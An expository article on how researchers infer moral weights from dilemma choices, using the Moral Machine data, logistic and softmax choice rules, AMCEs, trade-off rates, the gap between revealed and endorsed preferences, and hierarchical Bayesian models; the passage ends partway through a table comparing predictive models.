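# Inferring how people weigh moral considerations from their choices in dilemmas

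## Dilemma choices as data and the weighted-sum model

Researchers in psychology, economics and computer science infer how much a moral consideration matters to people from the choices they make when considerations conflict. Their data are dilemma choices, which are recorded decisions between two options that each have a moral drawback, such as which of two groups a car should hit or which of two patients should get the one available kidney. A single choice reveals little, because someone who gives the kidney to the younger patient may care about age, may care about some other difference between the two, or may have guessed. Given many choices in which the considerations vary independently, a statistical model can separate their influences and estimate a weight for each, a number that measures how strongly the consideration influences the choice and in which direction.

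Such weights have several uses. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) fitted them to explain how the mind resolves a dilemma, then used them to predict a given person's next answer. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) turned people's answers into a procedure that picks an outcome for a driverless car when every other option has failed. Both papers build on a weighted sum, which is simple enough to work through by hand.

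### The Moral Machine

Both groups also used the same data, which came from the Moral Machine, a website in ten languages where anyone can say what a driverless car should do in an unavoidable accident. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The researchers built the site to find out what the public expects of such cars, because they thought ethical rules for the cars would be useless if citizens rejected them.

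In every question, the brakes of a driverless car have failed, and the car can stay on course or swerve, but somebody dies in both cases. The people at risk are pedestrians on a zebra crossing or the car's own passengers, who die if the car hits a concrete barrier. Pedestrians may have a green signal, a red signal or no signal. The visitor sees a drawing of each outcome and clicks on the one they think is preferable. Questions that show two options and ask which should be chosen are called pairwise comparisons.

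There are twenty possible characters: man, woman, pregnant woman, baby in a stroller, elderly man, elderly woman, boy, girl, homeless person, large man, large woman, criminal, male and female executive, male and female athlete, male and female doctor, dog and cat. Each session has 13 scenarios. According to the supplement by Awad and colleagues, twelve come from six templates, two from each. The templates set pets against humans, people of lower social status against people of higher status, men against women, older against younger, less fit against fitter, and a group against the same group with extra members. The thirteenth scenario is completely random. Each side has between one and five characters.

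Beyond the template, the software randomly chooses which group dies if the car stays on course, whether a group is in the car or on the road, and what the signal shows. Because of this randomization, old pedestrians do not cross on red more often than young ones, so an analyst can tell a low regard for jaywalkers from a low regard for the old. The software excludes a few combinations that make no sense, such as jaywalking passengers. A raw comparison of passengers with pedestrians would therefore mix in the effect of the signal, so Awad and colleagues compared the two only in scenes without signals.

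By their count, the templates yield about 25.6 million distinct scenarios, not including the completely random ones. With some 40 million decisions, that is fewer than two answers per scenario on average, too few to score each scenario by how often people preferred one side. Answers about one scenario therefore have to inform estimates for others, which requires describing all the scenarios in the same terms.

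### A scene as a list of numbers

That description consists of features, which are properties of an option that the model takes as input, such as the number of people saved or how many of them crossed on red. The feature set is the complete list of features a model may use.

Kim et al. and Awad et al. both print the same scene as an illustration. A car can stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, or swerve into a barrier and kill its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. The scene has the form of an age scenario because each passenger has an older counterpart of the same sex on the road.

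Kim and colleagues describe each option by who survives it, starting with a list of 24 counts that cover the twenty character types and circumstances such as the signal. The list for swerving has a 2 under "elderly man", a 1 under "elderly woman" and a 3 under "red light". They then use a table of zeros and ones to convert the 24 counts into 18 more general features. An elderly woman, for example, adds one to "old" and one to "female". Noothigattu and colleagues skip that conversion and use 23 features: the twenty character counts, one for whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, one for the legality of the crossing, and one for the total head count.

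Four features are enough to do the calculation by hand: the number of people saved, how many of them are young, how many are old, and how many crossed on red. Swerving saves three old people who crossed on red, which gives the list (3, 0, 3, 3). Staying saves a child and two adults in the car, which gives (3, 1, 0, 0).

### Utility and the choice rule

The model scores each option by multiplying every feature by its weight and adding up the results. The score is the option's utility:

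u = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x is the list of features and w the list of weights. Suppose that a respondent has the following weights, which are invented.

| Feature | Weight | Swerve: count | Swerve: contribution | Stay: count | Stay: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Young | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Old | −0.2 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Crossing on red | −0.3 | 3 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 |
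| **Utility** | | | **0** | | **1.9** |

Staying has the higher utility. If people always took the better-scoring option, the model could stop there, but they don't. They waver, misread the drawing or respond to something outside the feature set. The model therefore needs a choice rule, a formula that turns a difference in utility into a probability. The usual one for two options is the logistic rule:

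P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_swerve − u_stay))

Swerving has a utility of 0 and staying on course has 1.9, so the difference is −1.9. The respondent therefore swerves with probability 1 / (1 + e^1.9), or about 0.13, and lets the car stay on course with probability 0.87. Equal utilities would give each option a probability of 0.5, and a gap of 4 would give the option with the higher utility a probability of about 0.98. Larger weights also make choices more predictable. Doubling all four weights in the table would cut the probability of swerving to about 0.02.

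The formula uses only the difference between the two options. Both save three people, so the weight of 0.5 per person cancels out, and changing it would not change the prediction. The gap of 1.9 comes from the child (0.4), the age of the three pedestrians (0.6) and the red signal (0.9). A respondent's answer to this scene therefore does not show how much weight they give to the number of people saved, or whether age or the signal decided their choice. Finding that out requires scenes that combine these factors differently.

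When there are more than two options, the logistic rule becomes the softmax rule. Each option's probability is e raised to its utility, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the options:

P(i) = e^uᵢ / Σⱼ e^uⱼ

With two options, the softmax rule reduces to the logistic formula. With three, it can give implausible probabilities. Suppose the car could stay on course in either of two lanes, with exactly the same result. The rule treats the second lane as a new option with a utility of 1.9, so the probability of swerving drops from 0.13 to 0.07, although nothing morally relevant has changed. This happens because the rule keeps the odds between any two options fixed, regardless of what other options are available. Pairwise comparisons avoid the problem because they never include a third option.

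### Where the model came from

In 1927 the psychologist Thurstone showed in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* how to recover a scale of value from inconsistent comparisons. He considered an observer who compares specimens, such as weights, shades of grey or samples of handwriting, two at a time. The observer sometimes gives different verdicts on the same pair. Thurstone supposed that this happens because the impression each specimen makes varies from one occasion to the next, and he defined his scale so that this variation follows a normal curve. The distance between two specimens can then be calculated from how often one is ranked above the other. In his simplest version, Case V, the impressions of all specimens vary equally. If one specimen is ranked above another 84 per cent of the time, which corresponds to one standard deviation on the normal curve, the two lie 1.41 units apart. Thurstone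 noted that the method would also work for opinions on disputed public issues.

Noothigattu and colleagues still used Thurstone's normal curve as their choice rule. It is similar in shape to the logistic curve but uses a different unit, so weights fitted under the two rules must be rescaled before they can be compared. The softmax form comes more from the work of the psychologist R. Duncan Luce, who in *Individual Choice Behavior* (1959) built a theory of choice on the assumption that the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available.

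Thurstone gave each specimen its own number. A collection of 25 million scenarios needs one weight per feature instead, an approach the economist Daniel McFadden (1972) used in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*. He wanted to explain choices such as whether to commute by car or by bus, and he wrote the utility of each mode in terms of known characteristics like travel time and cost. He also changed the meaning of the randomness. In his model, the traveller knows which option is best, but the analyst does not observe all of the traveller's reasons. If those unobserved reasons are independent across options and have a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like with a long upper tail, the softmax rule follows exactly.

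So the 0.13 in the example can be read in two ways. On Thurstone's reading, the same respondent would swerve about one time in eight if shown the scene repeatedly. On McFadden's, respondents with the same measured weights differ in ways the features leave out, and about one in eight of them would swerve every time. The formula is the same for both, and the two readings cannot be distinguished using data in which each person sees a scene only once.

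Marketing researchers developed a similar approach through experimental design. In conjoint analysis, which Paul Green and Vithala Rao introduced to marketing in 1971, researchers show people products that differ in several attributes at once and infer from their ratings or choices how much each attribute matters. Awad and colleagues treat the Moral Machine as a conjoint experiment with accidents in place of products. Their main analysis estimates how much a group's average chance of being spared changes when one attribute changes, but it doesn't estimate utilities.

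### Fitting the weights and checking them

In practice the choices are known and the weights are not. The standard way to find the weights is maximum likelihood. Start with some trial weights and compute, for each question, the probability that the model gives to the answer the person actually gave. Multiply these probabilities together. The product is the likelihood of the trial weights, and the best-fitting weights are those that make it as large as possible:

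L(w) = ∏ₜ pₜ^yₜ (1 − pₜ)^(1 − yₜ)

In this formula, pₜ is the predicted probability of swerving in scenario t, and yₜ is 1 if the respondent swerved and 0 if not. The exponents select the factor pₜ for a swerve and 1 − pₜ otherwise. A respondent who lets the car stay on course in the example scene contributes a factor of 0.87, and one who swerves contributes 0.13. If all the weights were zero, every answer would contribute 0.5, and the likelihood of a 13-question session would be about 0.0001. Weights that gave each answer a probability of 0.87 would raise it to about 0.16.

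Computers maximize the logarithm of the product, which turns the multiplication into a sum. With a linear utility and either choice rule, this function has no local maximum lower than its global maximum, so a search that keeps increasing it ends at the best fit. This let Noothigattu and colleagues fit a separate set of weights for each of 1,303,778 people.

Those individual weights may be unreliable, because each person had answered only about 14 questions and the model had 23 features. If someone saved the younger group every time, the likelihood can keep rising as the weight on youth grows, so that no finite weight is best. Noothigattu and colleagues measured the effect of having few comparisons per voter in a simulation with 20 artificial voters, ten features and known true weights. They checked how often the fitted and true weights led to the same collective choice among five options.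 The choices matched in 84.3 per cent of cases with 30 comparisons per voter and in 92.4 per cent with 100. The researchers acknowledge that 14 may be too few for accurate models of individuals. One remedy is a hierarchical model, which estimates each person's weights together with those of the group.

A model with enough free weights can reproduce thirteen answers by accident, so a good fit to the answers used in fitting proves little. The usual check is held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions among choices not used to fit the model. Kim and colleagues took 10,000 respondents who had finished a session, drew samples of up to 128 of them, fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and tested it on the remaining five. A prediction counts as correct if the person chose the option that the model gave a probability above one half. Coin-flipping scores 50 per cent. Even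 a model with exactly the right weights would score below 100 per cent, because people are not perfectly consistent. If the weights in the example were exactly right, the prediction "stay" would still be wrong 13 per cent of the time. Held-out accuracy also ignores how confident the model was, so a correct prediction made at 0.51 counts the same as one made at 0.99.

McFadden gave his own model a harder test by predicting demand for an option that did not yet exist. He recalled in Access Magazine that his team surveyed commuters in the San Francisco Bay Area before the BART rail system opened, and used the fitted model to predict that BART would carry 6.3 per cent of work trips. The official forecast was about 15 per cent, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2 per cent. By his own account, the team was partly right for the wrong reasons, because it had overestimated both how willing people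 were to walk to public transport and how many would use buses once the trains were running. A model can therefore predict new choices well even when some of its weights are wrong.

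## What an inferred weight does and does not mean

Under the logistic rule, a feature's weight is how much one more unit of the feature adds to the log-odds of choosing an option if the other features stay the same. The odds of an option are its probability divided by the probability of the alternative, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The respondent in the example lets the car stay on course with probability 0.87. That gives odds of about 6.7 to 1 and log-odds of 1.9, which is also the gap in utility. If one of the two adults in the car were a child, the weight of 0.4 on "young" would raise the log-odds to 2.3 and the probability to 0.91.

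How much a weight changes the probability of a choice depends on what the probability was before. The extra child adds four percentage points here, but would add ten if the respondent had been equally likely to choose either option. A weight's meaning also depends on the other features in the model. Because the example includes a feature for "old", the weight on "young" compares a child with an ordinary adult, and the difference between a child and an old person is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Without the "old" feature, the weight on "young" would compare children with everyone else, and its fitted value would change.

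### Weights are relative to noise

The logistic rule has a hidden setting. Written out in full, with s for the amount of noise in the person's choices, it is:

P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_swerve − u_stay)/s)

Doubling all the weights and the noise scale s leaves every probability unchanged, so choices determine only the weights divided by s. Researchers therefore fix the noise by convention. The logistic rule sets s to 1, while Noothigattu and colleagues give each option's utility a variance of one half. These conventions imply different amounts of noise, so the two rules produce weights in different units.

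Suppose a second respondent's inferred weights are twice as large as the first respondent's, so the second swerves with probability 0.02 instead of 0.13. The second respondent may care twice as much about every consideration, or may care just as much and answer with half the noise, perhaps because they looked at the drawings more carefully. Their choices fit both explanations equally well.

Trade-off rates are ratios of weights, so the noise cancels out and both respondents have the same rates. For each of them, the youth of one child makes up for 0.4 / 0.3 = 1.33 people having crossed on red. Trade-off rates are therefore better than raw weights for comparing two people or two countries, since a difference in raw weights may only mean that one group answered more carefully.

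In the Moral Machine data, the size of an inferred weight may depend partly on how well people understood the scene. Visitors could click a button to read a description of the scene, and Awad and colleagues found larger effects among those who did. They concluded that their main results may be underestimates, because some characters are hard to recognize in the drawings. Clearer information would make the effects larger by reducing noise in people's choices, without changing what they value. But visitors who read the descriptions may also differ from the rest in other ways.

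Trade-off rates become unstable when the weight in the denominator is close to zero. If the data are consistent with a weight on crossing on red anywhere between −0.05 and −0.55, the rate of 1.33 could be anything from 0.7 to 8. Trade-off rates also depend on units, so a rate per year on a waiting list is a tenth of the rate per decade.

### Average marginal component effects

The best-known numbers from the Moral Machine are average marginal component effects, or AMCEs, which are easy to mistake for weights. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) credits the measure to Hainmueller and colleagues (2014) and defines it as the average change in the probability of choosing an option when one attribute changes. The other attributes stay fixed during the change, and the result is then averaged over all their combinations. For age, this can be written as:

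AMCE = E[Y(young, a) − Y(old, a)]

Y is the probability that respondents spare a group. The variable a stands for all the other attributes, and E is the average over the combinations of these attributes that the experiment's design produces.

The first respondent's weights are enough to calculate one. Suppose the car threatens either a child or an old man, both on the road, in three equally common versions of the scene.

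| Version | Gap in utility | Probability of sparing the child |
|---|---|---|
| No signal | 0.6 | 0.646 |
| Old man crosses on red | 0.9 | 0.711 |
| Child crosses on red | 0.3 | 0.574 |
| **Average** | | **0.644** |

The respondent spares the child 64.4 per cent of the time and the old man 35.6 per cent, so the AMCE of youth is 0.29. Doubling all the weights raises it to 0.51, which is less than double because probabilities cannot go above 1. The AMCE therefore depends on noise, as the weights do, but it doesn't change in proportion to the weights.

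The AMCE also depends on which scenes the researchers show. Suppose half of the scenes now pit a child against another child, or an old man against another old man. The respondent's weights are the same as before, but age cannot affect the choice in the new scenes, so the AMCE falls to 0.14. Awad and colleagues faced this problem when they added some scenes with similar groups on both sides late in the project. They left these scenes out of the main results because they expected that including them would roughly halve the effects of age, sex, fitness, status and species.

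The results for pets show how much the design can matter. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025) gives a rounded AMCE of about 0.6 for sparing humans over pets. Yet in a separate analysis, Awad and colleagues found that the probability of sparing a cat was only 0.16 lower than that of sparing an adult man or woman. The first figure comes from scenes in which humans always face an equal number of pets, and the second from completely random scenes, in which a lone cat or adult may face as many as five characters. Respondents often sacrifice a lone adult to save a larger group, which probably limits how much less often they can spare a cat.

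The AMCE also averages over people. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* (2024) treats a weight as belonging to one decision maker, and the AMCE as an average over combinations of attributes and then over decision makers. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022) showed in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* that the AMCE can therefore point in the opposite direction from what most people prefer.

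For example, ten people judge scenes with one man and one woman, using the same three signal versions as before. Four of them always save the woman. The other six save whoever crossed legally, and save the man if there is no signal, so they save the woman in a third of the scenes. Over all ten people, women survive 60 per cent of the time, which is an AMCE of 0.2 in their favour, even though six of the ten prefer the man when nothing else differs. The four affect the average more because sex decides their answer in every scene.

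*Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Elections* defends the AMCE as the effect of an attribute on a candidate's expected share of the vote, however strong or varied voters' preferences are. This interpretation also fits the example, where 60 per cent of the answers favour saving the woman. An AMCE can support a claim about vote shares in scenes like those in the experiment, but not about what the majority thinks of men and women.

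### What the Moral Machine found

Awad and colleagues found the largest AMCEs for sparing humans over pets, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. The next largest were for sparing people who cross legally, people of higher status, fitter people, women and pedestrians. The smallest, 0.06, was for letting the car stay on course.

The AMCE for age was 0.49. Because the younger group always faced an older one, this means respondents spared the younger group about 74.5 per cent of the time and the older group 25.5 per cent. Some researchers report the first percentage, called a marginal mean, instead of the difference between the two. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey experiment on AI regulation, reports marginal means because they are better suited to comparing subgroups.

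The ranking of the nine effects partly reflects the scenes used to measure them. The effect of group size, for instance, combines scenes with one to four extra characters, so its place above age depends partly on that mix. The effect of social status comes only from scenes that set homeless people against executives.

The researchers then calculated all nine AMCEs separately for the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, put them on a common scale, and grouped countries with similar profiles. Three clusters came out:

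- The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries.
- The Eastern cluster contains countries such as Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.
- The Southern cluster contains Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

Compared with the other clusters, Eastern countries had a weaker preference for the young and for people of higher status. Southern countries had stronger preferences for both, as well as for women and fit people, and a weaker preference for humans over pets. These are differences in degree. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) points out that even Japan, which has the weakest preference for larger groups of all 130 countries, still prefers them, with an AMCE of 0.374.

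Respondents in more individualistic countries also had a stronger preference for saving more people, and those in countries with greater economic inequality had a stronger preference for saving higher-status characters. Personal background mattered less. The researchers analysed survey answers from 492,921 respondents and found that none of six personal characteristics, including sex, income and religiosity, split them into groups with opposite preferences.

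These results come from 2.3 million people who chose to visit a website. About 70 per cent were men, and most were in their twenties or thirties and had been to college. Awad and colleagues reweighted their American respondents to match census data on age, sex, income and education, and all the effects except the small one for pedestrians kept their direction and order. This is somewhat reassuring, but the reweighting is sound only if visitors to the site think like people of the same age, sex, income and education who never visited it.

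### Odds are not worth

Suppose that people choose a young patient over an old one 90 per cent of the time, with everything else equal. The odds are 9 to 1 and the log-odds are 2.2. Noothigattu and colleagues point out in a footnote that this doesn't mean people consider the young patient nine times as valuable. They were criticizing Freedman and colleagues' study of kidney exchange, which used such weights as measures of social benefit.

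The odds measure how reliably people prefer one option to another, and a small difference in value can produce a very reliable preference. If 99 per cent of people would rather save 101 lives than 100, the odds are 99 to 1, but nobody thinks that 101 lives are worth 99 times as much as 100.

The opposite error is also possible. In the running example, saving a child adds 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 to utility, and saving an old person adds 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the respondent is indifferent between saving one child and saving three old people. But when choosing between one child and one old person, they save the child only 65 per cent of the time, which is odds of 1.8 to 1. Doubling all the weights would raise those odds to 3.3 to 1, but the respondent would still be indifferent between one child and three old people.

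The figure of three is a trade-off rate, so it is closer to what people usually mean by relative value. Estimating it requires scenes with unequal numbers of people, because the weight per person otherwise cancels out. It also requires assuming that every additional life adds the same amount. Even then, the rate only describes how this respondent would trade one group for another. Awad and colleagues call one of their scene types "social value", but they explain that they mean how people commonly perceive the characters, and that they do not endorse valuing some humans above others.

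### From choices to policy

A correctly measured weight may still be a bad guide to what a machine should do. Getting from one to the other takes several premises:

1. People choose as if they had weights w.
2. They would stand by those weights after thinking about them.
3. The people in the sample, combined in this way, speak for the public that the machine will affect.
4. Weights measured in simplified scenes also apply to the situations the machine will meet.
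5. A machine should do what the public thinks it should do.

If all five hold, machines should use w. The model addresses only the first, and even there it provides little evidence about what individuals were thinking. Awad and colleagues note that respondents were free to weigh all nine factors or to follow a simple rule, such as always letting the car go straight. Either way, an analysis of the pooled answers would produce a number for every factor.

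Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, doubt that people would endorse the weights inferred from their choices, partly because most of their own respondents chose to treat people equally when the survey offered that option. They also imagine a version of the Moral Machine in which people choose between black and white characters. The combined answers might reveal a racial bias, but this would not mean that people want racist cars. The same could be true of sex, age or status.

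In their reply, Awad and colleagues used previously unpublished data. After a session, visitors could adjust nine sliders to show how important each factor should be, with the middle of each slider meaning equal treatment. The settings of 585,531 users confirmed strong preferences for humans, larger groups, the young and people who cross legally. For sex, fitness, protecting passengers and avoiding intervention, where the choices had shown only weak preferences, the most common setting was equal treatment.

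Social status was the exception, because people's choices had favoured high-status characters but on the slider they mostly asked for equal treatment. Awad and colleagues suggest that the choices may reflect an implicit bias, and that users would probably be unhappy if a car acted on it. The researchers' own data are therefore a reason not to use the inferred preference for at least one of the nine factors.

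The sliders are weaker evidence for the other factors, because each one started at an estimate based on the user's earlier choices. More than 99 per cent of users moved at least one slider, but the starting positions may still have influenced the final ones. The reply also raises the possibility that people's preferences are "fragmented" and not yet settled, so that different methods bring out different parts of them. In that case there may be no single set of weights for people to endorse.

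Besides the problem of self-selection, someone has to decide how much each country counts toward the inferred weights. Awad and colleagues consider counting countries in proportion to their number of visitors, counting them equally, or weighting them by population. Counting them equally would give Luxembourg as much influence as a much larger country, while weighting by population would let China and India dominate. They call each option defensible and open to criticism, and more data on people's choices in dilemmas cannot settle which to use.

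Weights inferred from an experiment may not apply outside it. In the Moral Machine, there is no uncertainty about who is a child or who will die, which Awad and colleagues admit is technologically unrealistic. A real car would have to act on uncertain classifications and risks of injury. The weight people give to the certain death of a recognized child does not show how much they would care about a 10 per cent risk to someone who might be a child.

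The claim that a machine should follow public opinion is a moral premise, and evidence about people's choices cannot establish it. Noothigattu and colleagues defend a version of it. They propose combining people's opinions, as a last resort after technical and legal solutions have failed, because philosophers have not agreed on principles that a machine could apply. They also quote the argument of Conitzer and colleagues that combining many people's views may give morally better results than using any one person's, because individual mistakes cancel out.

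That argument works for mistakes that differ from person to person, but averaging does not remove a bias that most respondents share. The preference for high-status characters looks like such a bias.

In 2017 a German ethics commission on automated driving agreed with most survey respondents in putting human life above animal life, but departed from the survey results by prohibiting any distinction by age or other personal features. Awad and colleagues argue that policymakers who refuse to favour children will have to explain why, and will face a backlash when a car eventually kills a child in such a dilemma. They do not claim that the commission was wrong, and they write that public preferences should not necessarily be the main basis for policy, though the cars will need public acceptance.

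This claim is more modest than the claim that machines should use w, and the data support it better, since it only requires the weights to predict how people will react. But the same article ends with the more ambitious hope that people will decide together what is right and ensure that machines "unerringly follow these moral preferences". That again makes public opinion the standard, which requires all five premises.

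### The same analysis applied to language models

Researchers have also put Moral Machine scenes to language models and calculated AMCEs from the answers. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto tested 52 models and found that many showed stronger versions of the average human preferences. GPT-4 had AMCEs above 0.9 for saving humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones, compared with about 0.6 for people. Some of that gap may arise because the models answer less randomly, which raises AMCEs even when the trade-off rates stay the same. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) compared 75 model configurations, mostly released in 2024 and 2025, and measured how far each one's nine AMCEs were from the human averages. The distance fell by about 21 per cent for every tenfold increase in model size, although size explained only half of the variation. Takemoto calls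 a small distance "alignment", which makes the human average the standard of good judgement. By this measure, a model that ignores social status is less aligned than an otherwise identical model that shares the human preference for executives over homeless people, even though respondents mostly rejected that preference when they set the sliders. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) used simpler choices between groups and found that models' answers can also depend on the surrounding text. A DeepSeek model normally saved six old people over five young ones, but it saved the young in six of eight trials when the prompt urged it to favour the old.

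## Individual and group weights in hierarchical Bayesian models

A person answers 13 dilemmas in a Moral Machine session, but Kim and colleagues' model has 18 weights for each person. Thirteen choices between two options have only 8,192 possible outcomes, so very different sets of weights often predict the same answers. Noothigattu and colleagues faced the same shortage of data when they fitted each voter separately.

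One solution is to ask each person more questions. Zoh, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, had each participant make 150 decisions about who should undergo a painful test, and their best model had only three parameters. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses the Moral Machine data but keeps only respondents with between 100 and 500 answers. These respondents completed about eight or more sessions, so they may not be typical even of the website's visitors.

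Kim and colleagues kept the short sessions but used a hierarchical model to learn more from each answer. They assumed that different characters share features, so an answer about one character is evidence about others. They also assumed that members of a group resemble each other, so one person's answers are evidence about another person's weights.

### From characters to features

Kim and colleagues write the conversion from 24 counts to 18 features as a matrix A of zeros and ones, with a row for each feature and a column for each count. Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020), in *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, list the 18 rows: intervention, male, female, young, old, infancy, pregnancy, large, fit, executive, doctor, homeless, criminal, human, non-human, passenger, legal crossing and illegal crossing. A corner of such a matrix looks like this:

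| | Elderly woman | Female doctor | Male doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Female | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Old | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Doctor | 0 | 1 | 1 |

If θ is the list of counts, the features are Aθ and the utility of an option is w·(Aθ). Each column of A lists the features that determine one character's utility. A female doctor adds the weights on "human", "female" and "doctor" to the utility of an option, so a choice about a female executive also helps to predict choices about female doctors.

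Because of this sharing, the model must put the same gap between a female and a male doctor as between a female and a male executive, so it can't represent someone who favours women in general but treats male and female doctors alike. Kim and colleagues chose the rows themselves, and that choice is partly a value judgement.

### A distribution for the group

The second assumption is that the weights of person i come from a multivariate normal distribution:

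wᵢ ~ Normal(wᵍ, Σᵍ)

Here wᵍ is the list of the group's 18 average weights, which Kim and colleagues call the group norm. The diagonal of the 18 × 18 covariance matrix Σᵍ holds the variance of each weight, which measures how much members of the group disagree about that feature. If the weight on "young" has a variance of 0.25, its standard deviation is 0.5, and about two-thirds of the group have a weight within 0.5 of the average.

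The other entries are covariances, which measure how much two weights vary together. Kim and colleagues expect a culture that highly values infancy to value pregnancy highly too. Suppose each weight has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the correlation between them is 0.8. If a respondent's weight on infancy is 1.0 above the group average, the model predicts a weight on pregnancy 0.8 above average, even if none of the respondent's dilemmas included a pregnant woman. The standard deviation of that prediction is 0.3, compared with 0.5 for a respondent with no data.

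Some of this correlation may reflect how carefully people respond rather than what they value. Because weights are relative to noise, a careless respondent gets smaller weights on every feature than a careful one with the same values. If a group includes both, weights that are usually positive will rise and fall together across people, and the model will treat this as a correlation between moral concerns.

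Economists use a similar model, the mixed logit. *MixDPO* (2026), which applies it to training language models, cites a proof by McFadden and Train that, under mild conditions, mixed logits can approximate any random utility model, meaning any model in which people choose the option with the highest utility and utilities vary randomly. The proof depends on letting the distribution of weights take whatever shape is needed, but Kim and colleagues allow only a normal distribution.

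### Priors, likelihood and posterior

A Bayesian model needs a prior, a distribution that says which values are plausible before any data come in. Combining the prior with the data gives the posterior, which says how plausible the values are afterwards. For the hierarchical model, the posterior is:

P(w, wᵍ, Σᵍ | choices) ∝ P(choices | w) · P(w | wᵍ, Σᵍ) · P(wᵍ | Σᵍ) · P(Σᵍ)

P(choices | w) is the likelihood from the one-person model, multiplied across all respondents. It is high when each person's weights predict that person's answers. P(w | wᵍ, Σᵍ) is high when people's weights are close to the group average, relative to how much the group varies. The last two factors are the priors on the average and on the covariance matrix.

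Kim and colleagues give the group average a normal prior centred on zero, so the expected preference on every feature is zero before any answers are observed. This prior has the same covariance matrix Σᵍ, so it is widest for the features on which members disagree most.

For Σᵍ itself they specify an LKJ distribution with parameter η = 2. The name comes from Lewandowski, Kurowicka and Joe, who developed a method for generating random correlation matrices. A correlation matrix has ones all along its diagonal. Taken literally, the prior would therefore fix the variance of every weight at 1, and the model could never learn that a group agrees about age but disagrees about social status. A complete specification gives the spread of the weights its own prior:

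Σᵍ = D R D, with R ~ LKJ(2) and σₖ ~ HalfNormal(1)

R is the correlation matrix, and D is a diagonal matrix of the 18 standard deviations σₖ. Kim and colleagues don't report a prior for the standard deviations, so the half-normal distribution, the positive half of a bell curve, is only an example here, though a common choice. Anyone reproducing their results would have to choose a prior, and the choice affects every individual's weights. A prior that favours small standard deviations makes the group look more uniform than it is.

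The parameter η controls how much the prior discounts strong correlations. With η = 1, all correlation matrices are equally plausible. With η = 2, a matrix's plausibility is proportional to its determinant, which for two features is 1 − r². A correlation of 0.8 is then 36 per cent as plausible as no correlation. The effect is stronger with 18 features, where each correlation has a prior standard deviation of only about 0.22. Inferring a strong correlation between the weights on infancy and pregnancy would therefore take strong evidence from the data.

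### Partial pooling in one dimension

A single weight is enough to show how the model combines a person with a group. Suppose that the group's mean weight on youth is 1.0 and that the variance between people is 0.25. One respondent's answers, fitted alone, give a weight of 3.0 with a sampling variance of 1.0, which is how much the estimate would vary if the same person answered many different sets of 13 questions. If the estimation errors are normal too, the posterior mean is an average of 3.0 and 1.0 in which each number counts in inverse proportion to its variance:

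posterior mean = (3.0/1.0 + 1.0/0.25) / (1/1.0 + 1/0.25) = (3 + 4) / (1 + 4) = 1.4

The person's own answers get a fifth of the influence and the group gets the rest. With a sampling variance of 0.05 instead, the result is (60 + 4) / (20 + 4), or about 2.7. Sampling variance shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of answers, so reaching 0.05 would take about 260 answers instead of 13. The pull toward the group average is called partial pooling. The prior also keeps the estimated weight on youth finite for respondents who save the younger group every time.

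The model also estimates the variance between people, 0.25 in this example, from the data. If the weights estimated separately for each person have a variance of 1.25 and sampling error accounts for 1.0 of it, the remaining 0.25 must be real disagreement.

Partial pooling is more accurate on average than either simpler alternative. The table gives each method's average squared error across the group, assuming that the weights are normally distributed and that the group's mean and variance are known.

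| Method | 13 answers | 260 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's answers alone | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| The group mean for everyone | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Partial pooling | 0.20 | 0.04 |

*Cognitive Noise and Altruistic Preferences* (2024), which fits a hierarchical model to choices about helping others, gives the same reason for partial pooling, that it reduces overfitting and so predicts new choices better. But the first column shows that 13 answers provide little information about a person. Most of the improvement over separate fitting comes from the group mean, and the person's own answers only reduce the error from 0.25 to 0.20.

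The estimates also make people look more alike than they are. In the 13-answer case, the posterior means have a variance of 0.05 across the group, a fifth of the true variance, so a researcher who plotted them would overestimate how much people agree. The researcher would need the covariance matrix to measure the group's diversity.

The full model has no formula this simple because its data are choices, not direct measurements of weights. Computers typically approximate the posterior by drawing thousands of sets of weights from it. Each person's estimated weights are still pulled toward the group's, and the covariances let what is learned about one weight affect the estimates of the others.

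### How well the model predicts

To illustrate the method, Kim and colleagues fitted the model to 1,287 answers from 99 randomly chosen respondents in Denmark. The model has 1,782 individual weights, plus 18 averages, 18 variances and 153 correlations for the group. Because there are more unknowns than answers, the estimates depend heavily on the priors. The inferred weights of three Danes shown in the paper differ visibly, but nobody knows these people's true weights.

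Predictions are easier to check. In a held-out test with samples of 4 to 128 people, Kim and colleagues compared the model with three simpler ones.

| Model | Weights on | Whose weights | Group distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1 | Characters and circumstances | One set for everyone | No |
| Benchmark 2 | 18 features | One set for everyone | No |
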